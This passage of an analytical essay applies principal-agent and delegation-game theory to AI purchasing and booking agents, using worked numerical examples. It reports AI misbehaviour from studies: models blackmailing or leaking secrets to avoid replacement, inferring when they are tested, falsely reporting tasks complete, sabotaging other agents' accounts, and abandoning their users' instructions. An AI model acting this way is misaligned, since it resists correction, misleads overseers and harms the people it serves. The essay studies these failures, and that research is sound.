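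Kerr attributes such reward systems partly to managers' preference for simple, countable standards and partly to some work being easier to see than the rest. He also suspects hypocrisy, where the organisation is content with the behaviour it rewards. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that an organisation often has to serve two contradictory goals and may sensibly reward one while hoping for the other. That probably works best when employees know about the unrewarded goal. An AI agent given only the rewarded goal has to infer that the other exists.

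### One agent with two tasks

Kerr's cases show people neglecting whatever their employers do not reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turn that observation into a model that also shows how strong a reward should be. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure, to teach the basic skills that they do.

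Apply the model to a human buyer who divides effort between bargaining over price, *p*, and checking suppliers' reliability, *q*. The company can measure bargaining but not checking. It pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of α pounds for each unit of bargaining. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, so let the buyer willingly do four units of each task. The personal cost of departing from that is

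cost = ½(*p* − 4)² + ½(*q* − 4)² + ½(*p* − 4)(*q* − 4).

The last term makes the tasks compete, because more of one makes each further unit of the other more tiring. The buyer increases each kind of effort until another unit costs as much as it pays. For bargaining that is α, and for checking it is nothing. Solving the two conditions gives

*p* = 4 + 4α/3 and *q* = 4 − 2α/3.

A £1 bonus leads the buyer to do 1.33 more units of bargaining and 0.67 fewer units of checking, even though the company never asked the buyer to check less.

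Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much the lost checking matters. Suppose a unit of bargaining is worth £1 to the company. The table shows the total value of the work minus the buyer's personal cost.

| Value of a unit of checking | No bonus | Bonus of £0.50 | Bonus of £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £4.00 | £4.50 | £4.67 |
| £1 | £8.00 | £8.17 | £8.00 |
| £2 | £12.00 | £11.83 | £11.33 |

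If checking is worthless, the company should pay a bonus of £1 for bargaining, which is its full value. If checking is worth as much as bargaining, a 50p bonus is best, and a £1 bonus does no better than none. If checking is worth twice as much as bargaining, any bonus for bargaining does harm.

The general formula for the best bonus when the second task is unmeasurable is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + *r*σ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

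B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe how much harder or easier effort on one task makes further effort on the same task or the other. The top line is the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. On the bottom line, *r* is the employee's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measure. A bonus based on a noisy measure makes pay depend partly on luck, and the employer has to compensate the employee for that risk. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

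Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best even when the worker doesn't mind risk. In their example, a building contractor divides his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care and helpful advice, which the homeowner can't. Both take him the same effort, and a job done with no care at all is worth nothing. Any bonus for punctuality makes him put all his attention into finishing on time. Under a fixed wage, he is willing to work up to some limit and doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he will follow the homeowner's instructions.

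The omitted-attribute result in the previous section assumes an incomplete proxy and shows what happens when an agent optimises it as far as possible. In principal-agent theory, the principal also chooses how strongly to reward the proxy, and may do best to reward it weakly.

### A reward function as an incomplete contract

A contract that also covered checking would still have gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the ideal of a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody writes one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or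 the peas are rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's actions during training, is incomplete for reasons similar to those that make contracts incomplete. Designers overlook some circumstances and decide that others aren't worth the engineering effort. Known methods can't teach some of the things designers want, much as courts can't verify some contract terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard a misspecified reward as normal and advise designers to plan for one.

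Human contracts are as incomplete as AI reward functions, but they usually work. In one example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. Its reward covers only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A person hired on the same terms would walk round the vase, expecting that breaking it would mean paying for the damage, losing the job, getting a bad reputation or feeling ashamed. The person therefore acts as if the contract had a term about vases. Courts, customs and shared understanding supply such missing terms. Agency law supplies a very broad one, the duty of loyalty, which *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains as a response to principals' inability to spell out every wish.

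Adding a rule about vases would not fix the robot. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the boxes might hold equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody would care about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to those patients. They conclude that an agent needs to predict how a community would judge an action in context and count disapproval against that action.

Language models have improved much more at prediction than at weighing the harm their actions would cause. In the constraint benchmark described in the previous section, models could usually identify their own serious violations as unethical when asked afterwards, but when acting they had put the target ahead of the ethical norm.

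Private knowledge is harder to supply. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), on software written by agents, warns against assuming that an agent will recover unwritten knowledge that its instructions leave out. Any model's training data includes a ban on illegal wages, but not a manufacturer's unwritten habit of never depending on one supplier for a vital part.

Economists also propose solving the problem of incomplete contracts by selling the firm to the agent, so that the agent bears all the consequences of its decisions. For AI, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret this as rewarding a system for the wider results of its work. A purchasing agent, for example, would be rewarded for the company's profit as well as for low unit cost. Reliability and storage affect profit, so nobody has to list them. But profit arrives late, depends on many other people's decisions, and still omits things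 the owners care about.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model of several tasks to AI directly. They begin with five axioms:

- The quality of the agent's work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has limited resources, such as computation.
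- As an agent gains tools, each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does some fixed share of the pairs of tools.

The main result uses the first four, and also assumes diminishing returns on each dimension. The agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the dimensions. The weights depend on λ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour instead of the principal's own values. An evaluated dimension has the weight λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, where *r* is its weight in the evaluation and *w* is its true value to the principal. A dimension outside the evaluation has only the weight (1 − λ)*w*.

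The retailer from the previous section illustrates this. It has ten units to divide between speed and quality, and the resulting value is √speed + √quality. In this example, the evaluation covers only speed, and *w* and *r* both equal 1.

| λ | Speed | Quality | Value to the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.47 |
| 0.2 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 4.44 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.24 |
| 0.8 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 3.72 |
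| 1 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 3.16 |

Wang and Huang prove that for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, a dimension outside the evaluation never gets more than its ideal share, and the principal gets less than the best possible value. They call this an equilibrium because the agent is responding optimally to the evaluation. Fixing one exploit therefore leaves the cause in place. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, which at λ = 0.2 is under 1 per cent, an amount most companies would accept.

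Wang and Huang's reading of their second axiom is open to doubt, although they consider their axioms undeniable. They argue that an evaluator giving one overall score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated it is. Yet an evaluator that reported √speed + √quality would give a single number and lead the agent to the even split. Distortion depends on whether the score ignores or misweights something, not on how many scores there are. Evaluations of purchasing usually do ignore something, so the result applies to them, but not to finite evaluation in general.

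Their "distortion index", the agent's weight on a dimension divided by its true value, is also less accurate than they claim. They state that a dimension gets too much effort exactly when its index exceeds 1, but in the table, speed gets too much effort in every row except the first, even though its index is always exactly 1. The index is still a useful rough guide to which dimensions an agent may neglect.

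Wang and Huang use the fifth axiom to predict that giving the same model more tools will lower quality on the dimensions that nobody evaluates, but they leave the experiment to future work. If every pair of tools interacts, 5 tools create 15 dimensions of quality, 20 create 210 and 100 create 5,050. A company that runs two checks per tool would cover 67, 19 and 4 per cent of these dimensions respectively. Coverage falls towards zero unless the number of checks grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. However, this count treats all dimensions alike, and many pairs of tools may interact in ways that hardly matter.

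### Whether AI agents fit the theory

Rauba and colleagues make the broadest claim, that researchers should treat multi-agent systems as principal-agent problems. They have in mind a supervisor, either a person or a language model, that divides a task among AI agents and combines their reports. Agents that serve different principals raise further problems. The argument has three premises:

- Each agent receives information, such as documents and tool results, that the supervisor doesn't automatically see.
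- Observing everything the agents do would be costly.
- The agents' goals may conflict with the supervisor's.

The first two imply that some relevant information stays hidden. Adding the third produces agency loss.

One objection to the first two is that software is far easier to inspect than an employee. A company can log every tool call its agent makes. It can also give a thousand copies of the agent the same task with one fact changed and compare the results, which it can't do with an employee. Rauba and colleagues reply that reading the logs may take longer than doing the task. In January 2026, when they wrote, models could complete tasks that take people about five hours, and newer models handle longer ones. A supervising model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind its choice.

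These replies show that inspection has a cost, which is enough for Jensen and Meckling's theory to apply, but not that the cost is as high as it is with people. A company can make hidden action by its own agents much harder by reviewing a random sample of their complete logs, though it has no such access to a counterparty's agents. Testing copies of an agent should also reduce hidden information, as long as agents behave the same way in tests as at work. Rauba and colleagues cite evidence that models try to infer whether someone is testing them. Reid and colleagues add that small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter what a model does, so a test may be a poor guide to behaviour at work even if the model doesn't detect it.

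To support the third premise, Rauba and colleagues cite scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. In simulations run by Lynch and others, models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Rauba and colleagues classify concealed harmful acts as hidden action, and good behaviour designed to win trust for later misuse as hidden information. They admit that the distinction is less clear for AI because it is uncertain when an AI agent enters into a "contract".

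Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an incomplete reward is enough to create a conflict between an AI agent and its principal, even if the agent has no secret goal. This is a more modest basis for the premise that their interests conflict, and it fits ordinary business better.

Economic models also assume that agents maximise something consistently. People often don't. Rauba and colleagues argue that the assumption suits AI agents better because developers train them to optimise an objective, but this training doesn't guarantee that an agent's objective will be stable afterwards. Some agents in the constraint benchmark broke rules only when nobody had ordered them to hit the target, which a stable preference for hitting targets would be unlikely to produce. The theory is therefore more reliable for predicting the direction of an agent's errors than for predicting what it will do in a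 particular case.

### Without wages or the fear of dismissal

An AI agent earns no salary and doesn't get tired, so there is no direct equivalent of the gold-mine bonus, which was meant to pay the miner for unwelcome effort. The trade-off between motivating employees and protecting them from bad luck also disappears.

The two-task model loses less when applied to AI agents. The bonus α can stand for the weight that a measure has in an agent's training or instructions, and limits on time, computation or money can take the place of tiredness. Holmstrom and Milgrom state that their analysis doesn't depend on risk aversion. Setting *r* to zero reduces the formula's denominator to 1, and the best weight is then the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The case for a weak reward still holds, provided that the tasks compete for a limited resource. An agent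 with ample time and computation could both negotiate hard and check every supplier, but it would still have to choose between a cheap supplier and a reliable one.

The fixed-wage result has a plausible counterpart in AI agents. A language model will usually follow an instruction even without a numerical target, much as the contractor follows the homeowner's wishes when neither task earns a bonus. The theory also fits the simulated economy in the previous section, where agents broke wage law because of a tightening cost target. However, no experiment described so far has varied the strength of a target to find which strength works best.

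Threats are much less useful. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that the law does not generally recognise an AI agent as a person that can be liable for a breach, though the people or companies behind it may be. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that to give the agent itself an incentive, the law would need a way to divide AI systems into distinct agents with stable, coherent goals and to attribute actions to each. Dismissal is also ambiguous. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes revoking an agent's authority to act for a principal from shutting it down, and a customer may hold the first power while a vendor holds the second. A company that revokes its agent's authority and starts another copy of the same model has not meaningfully replaced the agent.

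Bonding in Jensen and Meckling's sense can still work if the vendor provides the guarantee. A vendor that promises to refund losses from unauthorised orders has a reason to improve its product, even though the AI agent has nothing to lose.

### The specification-execution gap

An incomplete contract fails because of what the principal left out. The specification-execution gap can appear even when the instructions are complete.

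Unlike employees who shirk, AI agents can fail to do what the principal wants without any conflict of interest. Reid and colleagues observe that language models invent answers, lose track of long tasks and misstate their confidence. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) describes agents that understand the required order of steps but carry them out wrongly, or announce that a task is complete before it is. Suppose a company tells its agent to obtain a supplier's safety certificate before ordering. The agent places the order, requests the certificate afterwards and reports that it has done both. A bonus would not help, because the agent was already willing to follow the instruction. In the standard model, the principal's measurements can be noisy, but the agent is assumed to carry out the choice it made.

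Some gaps do resemble the self-interest described in textbooks. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts and then had to perform them. They tended to break the contracts when that was convenient, and they left out contingencies that ordinary language would have let them include. Prohibiting breaches, or giving the agents incentives based on repeated dealings, made breaches less common but often substantially reduced the agents' gains. Incentives can evidently affect an agent that has no wage, at least when its instructions describe them.

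Restricting what an agent can do helps whatever the reason it departs from its operator's intentions. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026), on cryptocurrency trading, defines a "delegation gap" as the expected loss from actions that an agent can execute but its operator did not intend to authorise. If a purchasing agent can spend £50,000 and its company expects no order above £5,000, the expected loss from orders between those figures is part of the gap. Lowering the limit to £5,000 prevents those orders, whether the agent would have placed them because it misread something, had a badly chosen target or was deceived. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes explicit limits on resources and time, with rules that stop the total from growing when one agent delegates to another.

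Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that when an employer can't measure a worker's performance well, restrictions can take the place of rewards. They also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person, under strong incentives, and the rest to another. A company can easily do this with software by having one agent seek low prices and another check the suppliers. But if both agents are copies of one model, they may misread an instruction in the same way, and someone still has to judge whether the second agent checked properly.

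## Failures of control and failures of cooperation

Better incentives and tighter limits can make an agent act more as its company wants. But a company's results also depend on other companies' agents, and even when each agent serves its own company well, all the companies can end up worse off than necessary. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a way to distinguish failures of control from failures of cooperation and to estimate how much each contributes to a loss.

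A delegation game consists of two games that share the same actions, all taken by the agents. The payoffs in the first game describe what each agent pursues, and those in the second describe what each principal gets from the agents' choices. When an agent has a proxy objective, its own payoff is the proxy and its principal's payoff is the goal.

A control failure occurs when an agent does not act as its principal would prefer. A cooperation failure occurs when agents each serve their principals but together produce an outcome that is worse for those principals as a group than another available outcome.

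### Two ships and two ports

Sourbut and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a seafront road. The same payoffs can apply to shipping. Suppose a grocer and a furniture importer each have an AI agent that books a port for the day's ship. Port A is worth £6,000 to each company and Port B is worth £2,000. If both ships go to the same port, congestion costs each company £3,000 at A or £2,000 at B.

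| Grocer's ship | Importer's ship | Grocer gets | Importer gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A | B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B | A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each agent pursues exactly what its company wants. If the other ship is going to A, an agent gets 3 by choosing A and 2 by choosing B. If the other ship is going to B, it gets 6 by choosing A and nothing by choosing B. Both agents therefore choose A and get 3 each, although they would average 4 by going to separate ports. Since each company has perfect control of its agent, the average loss of 1 per company is a failure of cooperation.

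Neither company would volunteer for Port B, because it would get 2 there instead of 3. They could take turns over many shipments, or the company using A could pay 2 to the other, which would leave each with 4. Both options require an agreement that the two companies can rely on.

Now suppose the importer moves its warehouse close to Port B, so that B is worth 6 to it and A only 2. Nobody updates its agent, so the agent still pursues A.

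| Grocer's ship | Importer's ship | Grocer gets | Importer gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| A | B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | B | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Both ships still go to A. The companies now average 1, when they could average 6. This is a control failure, and correcting the importer's agent is enough to fix it. With the right payoffs, that agent chooses B whatever the grocer's agent does, so the congestion disappears without any agreement.

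An observer at the harbour would see the same queue at Port A in both cases. If the companies mistook the control failure for a cooperation failure and had their agents take turns, each company would get 6 on half the days and 2 on the others. Each company's average would rise from 1 to 4 but no further, because the agents would go to the wrong ports half the time.

### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues divide both control and cooperation into alignment, which concerns what the players want, and capability, which concerns how well they pursue it. This gives four measures, each ranging from 0 to 1.

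Doubling every payoff or adding a constant leaves a player's preferences unchanged, so payoffs can be compared between players only after rescaling. In their simulations, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the player's average payoff across all outcomes and divide by the size of what remains. The rescaled payoffs are vᵢ for agent *i* and Vᵢ for its principal. The divisors, mᵢ for the agent and Mᵢ for the principal, measure how strong their preferences are.

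Individual alignment is the closeness of an agent's preferences to its principal's:

IAᵢ = 1 − ½‖Vᵢ − vᵢ‖,

where the double bars stand for distance. It is 1 when the preferences are identical and 0 when they are opposite. With this rescaling and ordinary straight-line distance, it depends only on the correlation between the two sets of payoffs. After the importer's move, that correlation is −0.41 and the agent's alignment is 0.16.

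Individual capability is the share of the available payoff that an agent obtains, taking the other agents' behaviour as fixed:

ICᵢ = (payoff obtained − worst possible) ÷ (best possible − worst possible).

When the grocer's ship is going to A, the importer's agent scores 3 by its own objective if it chooses A and 2 if it doesn't. If it chooses A nine times in ten, its capability is 0.9. An agent that always books the wrong port for the importer has a capability of 1 when that port scores highest by the agent's own objective.

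Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary agent that pursues the total of everyone's payoffs. If μ stands for the rescaled total, then

CA = 1 − Σ (mᵢ/Σmⱼ)‖μ − vᵢ‖.

The weights make agents with stronger preferences count for more. Collective alignment is 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences, and it is 0.35 for the two shipping agents. Collective alignment limits how far the best attainable average can fall below the ideal, which is the average if every player could have its favourite outcome at once. In the original port game, the ideal is 6 and the best attainable average is 4.

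A low score doesn't prove that such a gap exists. After the importer's move, the two companies' own collective alignment is only 0.41, yet both get their favourite outcome when the grocer uses A and the importer uses B. The score is low because they disagree about the other three outcomes.

Collective capability measures how far the agents overcome their separate incentives. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Let w_max be the highest average the agents could reach, w_eq the average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and w_err the lowest average that agents with their individual capabilities might settle on. Collective capability is CC if the agents achieve an average of at least

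w_err + CC × (w_max − w_eq).

For two individually perfect shipping agents, w_err and w_eq are both 3 and w_max is 4. Their collective capability is 0 if they always queue at A, 1 if they always use separate ports, and 0.5 if they guarantee an average of 3.5. The score is the same whether they coordinate through a contract, an exchange of messages or a harbour master's timetable.

| Measure | Both companies prefer A | Importer has moved |
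|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment of grocer's agent | 1 | 1 |
| Individual alignment of importer's agent | 1 | 0.16 |
| Individual capability of both agents | 1 | 1 |
| Collective alignment of the agents | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Collective capability | 0 | 0 |
| Companies' average, and the best available | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 |

### The bound on the principals' loss

Sourbut and colleagues' main theorem limits the principals' loss, which is the best average they could have had minus the average they get:

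loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w_eq − w_err) + (1 − CC)(w_max − w_eq)] + R.

- The sum over Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) is the allowance for misaligned agents, and it is larger for principals with strong preferences. There are *n* principals, and K is a constant that equals 1 for straight-line distance.
- The difference w_eq − w_err is the allowance for individual mistakes.
- The term (1 − CC)(w_max − w_eq) is the allowance for agents that fail to cooperate.
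- The factor *r* converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs. Each pair has its own conversion rate, Mᵢ/mᵢ, and *r* lies between the lowest and the highest.
- The remainder R accounts for differences between those rates. It disappears if all the rates are equal or, with a suitable choice of *r*, if the agents are in perfect collective alignment.

In the original port game, every term in the bound is zero except the allowance for failed cooperation, which is 1 × (4 − 3) = 1, exactly what the companies lose. After the importer's move, the bound is about 9.6, of which 8.7 is for misalignment. The companies actually lose 5, the largest loss possible in the game, so the bound is true but uninformative. The theorem is more useful for identifying possible sources of loss than for predicting how large a loss will be.

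The remainder can matter even when control and cooperation both look perfect. Suppose the grocer's cargo in the original game is worth ten times as much, so that all its payoffs are ten times higher, but its agent still scores the ports at 6 and 2. The agent ranks the outcomes as the grocer does, so its individual alignment is still 1. If the agents cooperate by sending only the importer's ship to A, they get the highest average by their own scores, which is 4. The grocer gets 20 and the importer 6, an average of 13. The companies would have averaged 16.5 if both ships had queued at A.

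Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect individual alignment, individual capability and collective capability guarantee only a Pareto-optimal result, in which no principal could do better without another doing worse. Guaranteeing the best average outcome as well requires equal conversion rates.

### Perfect control with a bad outcome

In the port game, congestion removes a quarter of the attainable average. Sourbut and colleagues' Lemma 2 shows that a far greater loss is possible even with perfect control. Their proof uses a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

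Suppose two companies' agents can each share an honest sales forecast or withhold it. If both share, each company gains £99. If both withhold, each gains £1. If only one withholds, its company gains £100 and the other gains nothing. Whatever the other agent does, withholding earns an agent's company £1 more, so two loyal and competent agents both withhold, and each company gains £98 less than if both had shared. In the lemma, shrinking that £1 advantage brings the loss as close as one likes to the full range of possible payoffs.

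Agents can also fail to cooperate when their interests are almost identical. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $100, and both receive the lower one. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price also gets a $2 bonus and the other pays a $2 penalty. Their payoffs never differ by more than $4, so both want prices to be high. But each gains by undercutting the other by a dollar, and the only equilibrium is for both to name $2. Sourbut and colleagues use a version of this game to show that collective alignment can approach 1 while the players lose nearly everything they could have gained.

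Language models behave much as these proofs predict. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, play four games of this type and told each to maximise its own points. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the newer models almost always defected. The researchers then gave the models four kinds of help.

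| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One game, no help | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with some record of their past play | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can choose on the players' behalf | 0.70 |
| A contract for payments that depend on what each player does | 0.80 |

This scale is close to collective capability, although it reports an average instead of a guaranteed minimum. The same models score from 0.07 to 0.80, so collective capability depends heavily on the institutions around the agents, and a company can't secure it by choosing a better model. In the experiment, the software also enforced the contracts perfectly, which most suppliers can't count on.

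Agents sometimes cooperate without such help. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate when they had the opportunity, both in sharing a network's capacity and in a market where firms choose how much to produce. The researchers caution that the results depend on the prompt and the model.

### Small errors that compound

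When an agent working alone obtains 95 per cent of what is available, its principal loses 5 per cent. Lemma 5 shows that once several agents interact, their individual capability no longer limits losses in this way.

Suppose two companies each have an agent that can book a delivery through a shared portal, by email or not at all. If both agents use the portal, each earns its company £100. An agent that uses the portal alone earns £1. An email booking earns 95p if the other agent isn't using the portal and nothing if it is. An agent that makes no booking earns nothing. The portal is the best choice whatever the other agent does, so two perfect agents earn £100 each.

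If both agents use email, each could gain only 5p by switching alone, so each has a capability of 0.95, but each company earns 95p instead of £100. No serious mistake would be visible in either agent's own records, because the large loss comes from the combination of their choices.

The lemma proves that such games exist but does not show how common they are. In many games, mistakes do much less harm. In the port game, as long as at least one agent has a capability of 0.8 or more, the worst result the two can settle on is still the ordinary queue at A. Mistakes can even help. If each agent wrongly books B one time in ten, the ships sometimes avoid each other by accident, and the average rises from 3 to 3.15.

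### Simulated games and the problem of measurement

Sourbut and colleagues tested how the measures behave in ordinary cases by generating random delegation games with about ten possible outcomes each. They varied one measure in steps, held the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games at each step. The principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The overall pattern held in further runs with up to about 1,000 outcomes and the other measures fixed at values from 0 to 1, but the bound became looser.

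Part of this result follows from the method. For each game, the program kept only the outcomes in which the agents' average payoff met the threshold set by their capabilities, so higher collective capability necessarily raised the agents' payoffs. The method did not guarantee that the principals would gain too, but with individual alignment at 0.9 they usually would. The payoffs were also random, whereas those in trade between companies are structured. For example, some gains exist only if both sides agree.

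A company that wanted to use the measures would have to estimate them from what it could observe. In tests on 100 random games of various sizes, alignment was far easier to infer than capability. A company can estimate alignment by comparing the agent's and the principal's payoffs in recorded outcomes. Capability is harder to estimate because it depends on what the agents could have achieved but didn't, and those outcomes may never occur. The company would also have to observe the agents acting both separately and together, since it can't infer skill at one from skill at the other.

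Even then, Sourbut and colleagues' method gives only an upper limit on capability. For collective capability, this limit is the lowest observed average divided by the highest. If the two shipping agents sometimes queue at A and sometimes happen to use separate ports, the limit is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, even though their guaranteed performance corresponds to a collective capability of 0.

The finding about alignment offers companies limited reassurance, because the test data included the agents' payoffs. A language model has no list of payoffs to inspect, and the constraint benchmark's results suggest that its preferences may not be stable. A company also rarely knows how much an outcome is worth to its counterparty.

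Looking at behaviour alone can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined 8,807 pieces of private reasoning by agents that could help one another without losing anything themselves. The less cooperative models understood the shared objective but chose to treat information as something to bargain with. This is closer to a control failure, because the agents had a cooperative objective and didn't pursue it, even though it looks like a cooperation failure from outside.

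### When control and cooperation pull apart

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are mathematically independent, meaning that any one can take any value while the other three stay fixed. With real agents, however, a single act can change several at once.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to disable each other's accounts and shut down each other's software. Their incompatible instructions made some conflict unavoidable. But few users who ask for a program in a particular language would want their agent to attack a colleague's work, so the sabotage was probably a failure of control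 as well as of cooperation.

One of the models tested, Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losing agents gave up their users' instructions. That ended the conflict, but two of the three users lost what they had asked for in a contest they had never agreed to. An agent needs some authority to make concessions, and a delegation game can represent that authority only in the payoffs.

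Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't arise naturally from greater intelligence or from the alignment of each agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that aligning agents with different actors can't prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge.

### One agent for each principal

Sourbut and colleagues assume that principals and agents are paired one to one, which they acknowledge is a simplification. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that in practice the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user may all have a claim on an agent's behaviour. The importer might want its agent to share booking data with the grocer's agent, while the vendor's rules forbid it. The agent would then have one alignment score for the importer and another for the vendor, and someone would have to decide which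 one counts.

Conversely, one AI system sometimes advises many companies. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) treats such systems as the real strategic actors and relates them to routing games in which each player controls a divisible share of the traffic. A single system that booked for both the grocer and the importer could send their ships to different ports, and would also decide which company got the better port.

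Separate copies of the same model don't have that advantage, and may do worse than two unrelated agents. The port game rewards agents for choosing differently, and Anthropic found that copies tend to choose alike. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their part of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for limited computing capacity submitted 2.4 million job requests in one run, and the system accepted 117 of them.

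### Delegation and instructions in practice

The model also assumes that principals delegate completely. Real companies approve large orders themselves, override their agents and call each other. Two managers could settle the port problem in a five-minute call. A manager could also undo an arrangement between the agents by rebooking a ship manually. Sourbut and colleagues leave cases where principals also act to future work. They also don't consider that a company might choose its agent's objective to influence its rivals.

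A company may also have good reason to give its own agent false information. In an example from *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026), an agent's safety rule limits bids to 40 per cent of the value its principal reports, but the best bid is half the true value. If a berth at the port is worth £100 to the importer, an honest report leads to a bid of £40, while a report of £125 leads to the best bid of £50.

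Dube proves that the most a principal can gain by misreporting equals the agent's "within-range regret". This is the difference between the payoff from the best action that any report could make the agent take and the payoff from the action it takes after an honest report. Honest reporting is therefore optimal only when it already produces the best action within reach. If a safety rule moves the agent away from that action but leaves it reachable through some other report, honest reporting is no longer optimal. When Dube imposed a bidding cap on commercial language models from five providers, honest reports left money unclaimed with every model, and exaggerated reports recovered it.

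This matters for measuring control because an analyst would naturally look for a company's payoffs in its instructions. An analyst who did so here would overestimate the berth's value by 25 per cent, and might judge the agent too timid when it was bidding exactly what the importer wanted.

### Whose losses count

Averaging the principals' payoffs gives each of them equal weight. In the original port game, a grocer that gets 6 every day and an importer that gets 2 have the best possible average, so the measured loss is zero, even though the importer would have done better in the queue. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly argues that a single system can perform almost perfectly and still be misaligned because it serves one group of principals at the expense of others.

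Equal weighting also treats a pound as worth the same to everyone. A £5,000 loss might close a small haulier and go unnoticed at a supermarket chain, but in the average, a £5,000 gain for the chain would cancel out the haulier's loss. Sourbut and colleagues note that their concepts don't depend heavily on using the average, so an analyst could give the haulier more weight. But someone would have to choose the weights, and the companies would have reason to disagree about them.

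The payoffs don't include losses to people outside the game, such as residents when lorries from Port A block their street. Hammond and colleagues separate collusion from other multi-agent failures because agents should not cooperate in some settings, such as markets. Two sellers' agents that agreed to raise prices could score perfectly on collective capability while their customers paid more. Adding the customers as principals would include their losses in the average, but every principal in Sourbut and colleagues' model has an agent, and customers usually have none when sellers set their prices.

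## Giving an agent a different objective on purpose

A principal sometimes gains by giving its agent an objective that differs from its own goal, because of how other people's agents respond. Strategic delegation means choosing an agent, or an agent's objective, for its effect on what others do. An agent given a different objective for this reason would be misaligned by Sourbut and colleagues' measure of individual alignment, even if it earned its company more than a perfectly aligned agent could.

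### Commitment through a delegate

The idea comes from bargaining theory. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up some freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

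A delegate can serve the same purpose as the bet. The principal can give the delegate instructions that are hard to change and visible to the other side. For example, a board might authorise its buyer to spend up to $16,000 and then be unable to meet again for months. Or the principal can choose a delegate with different incentives. Schelling's example is an insurance company. It can threaten to go to court more credibly than a motorist can because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

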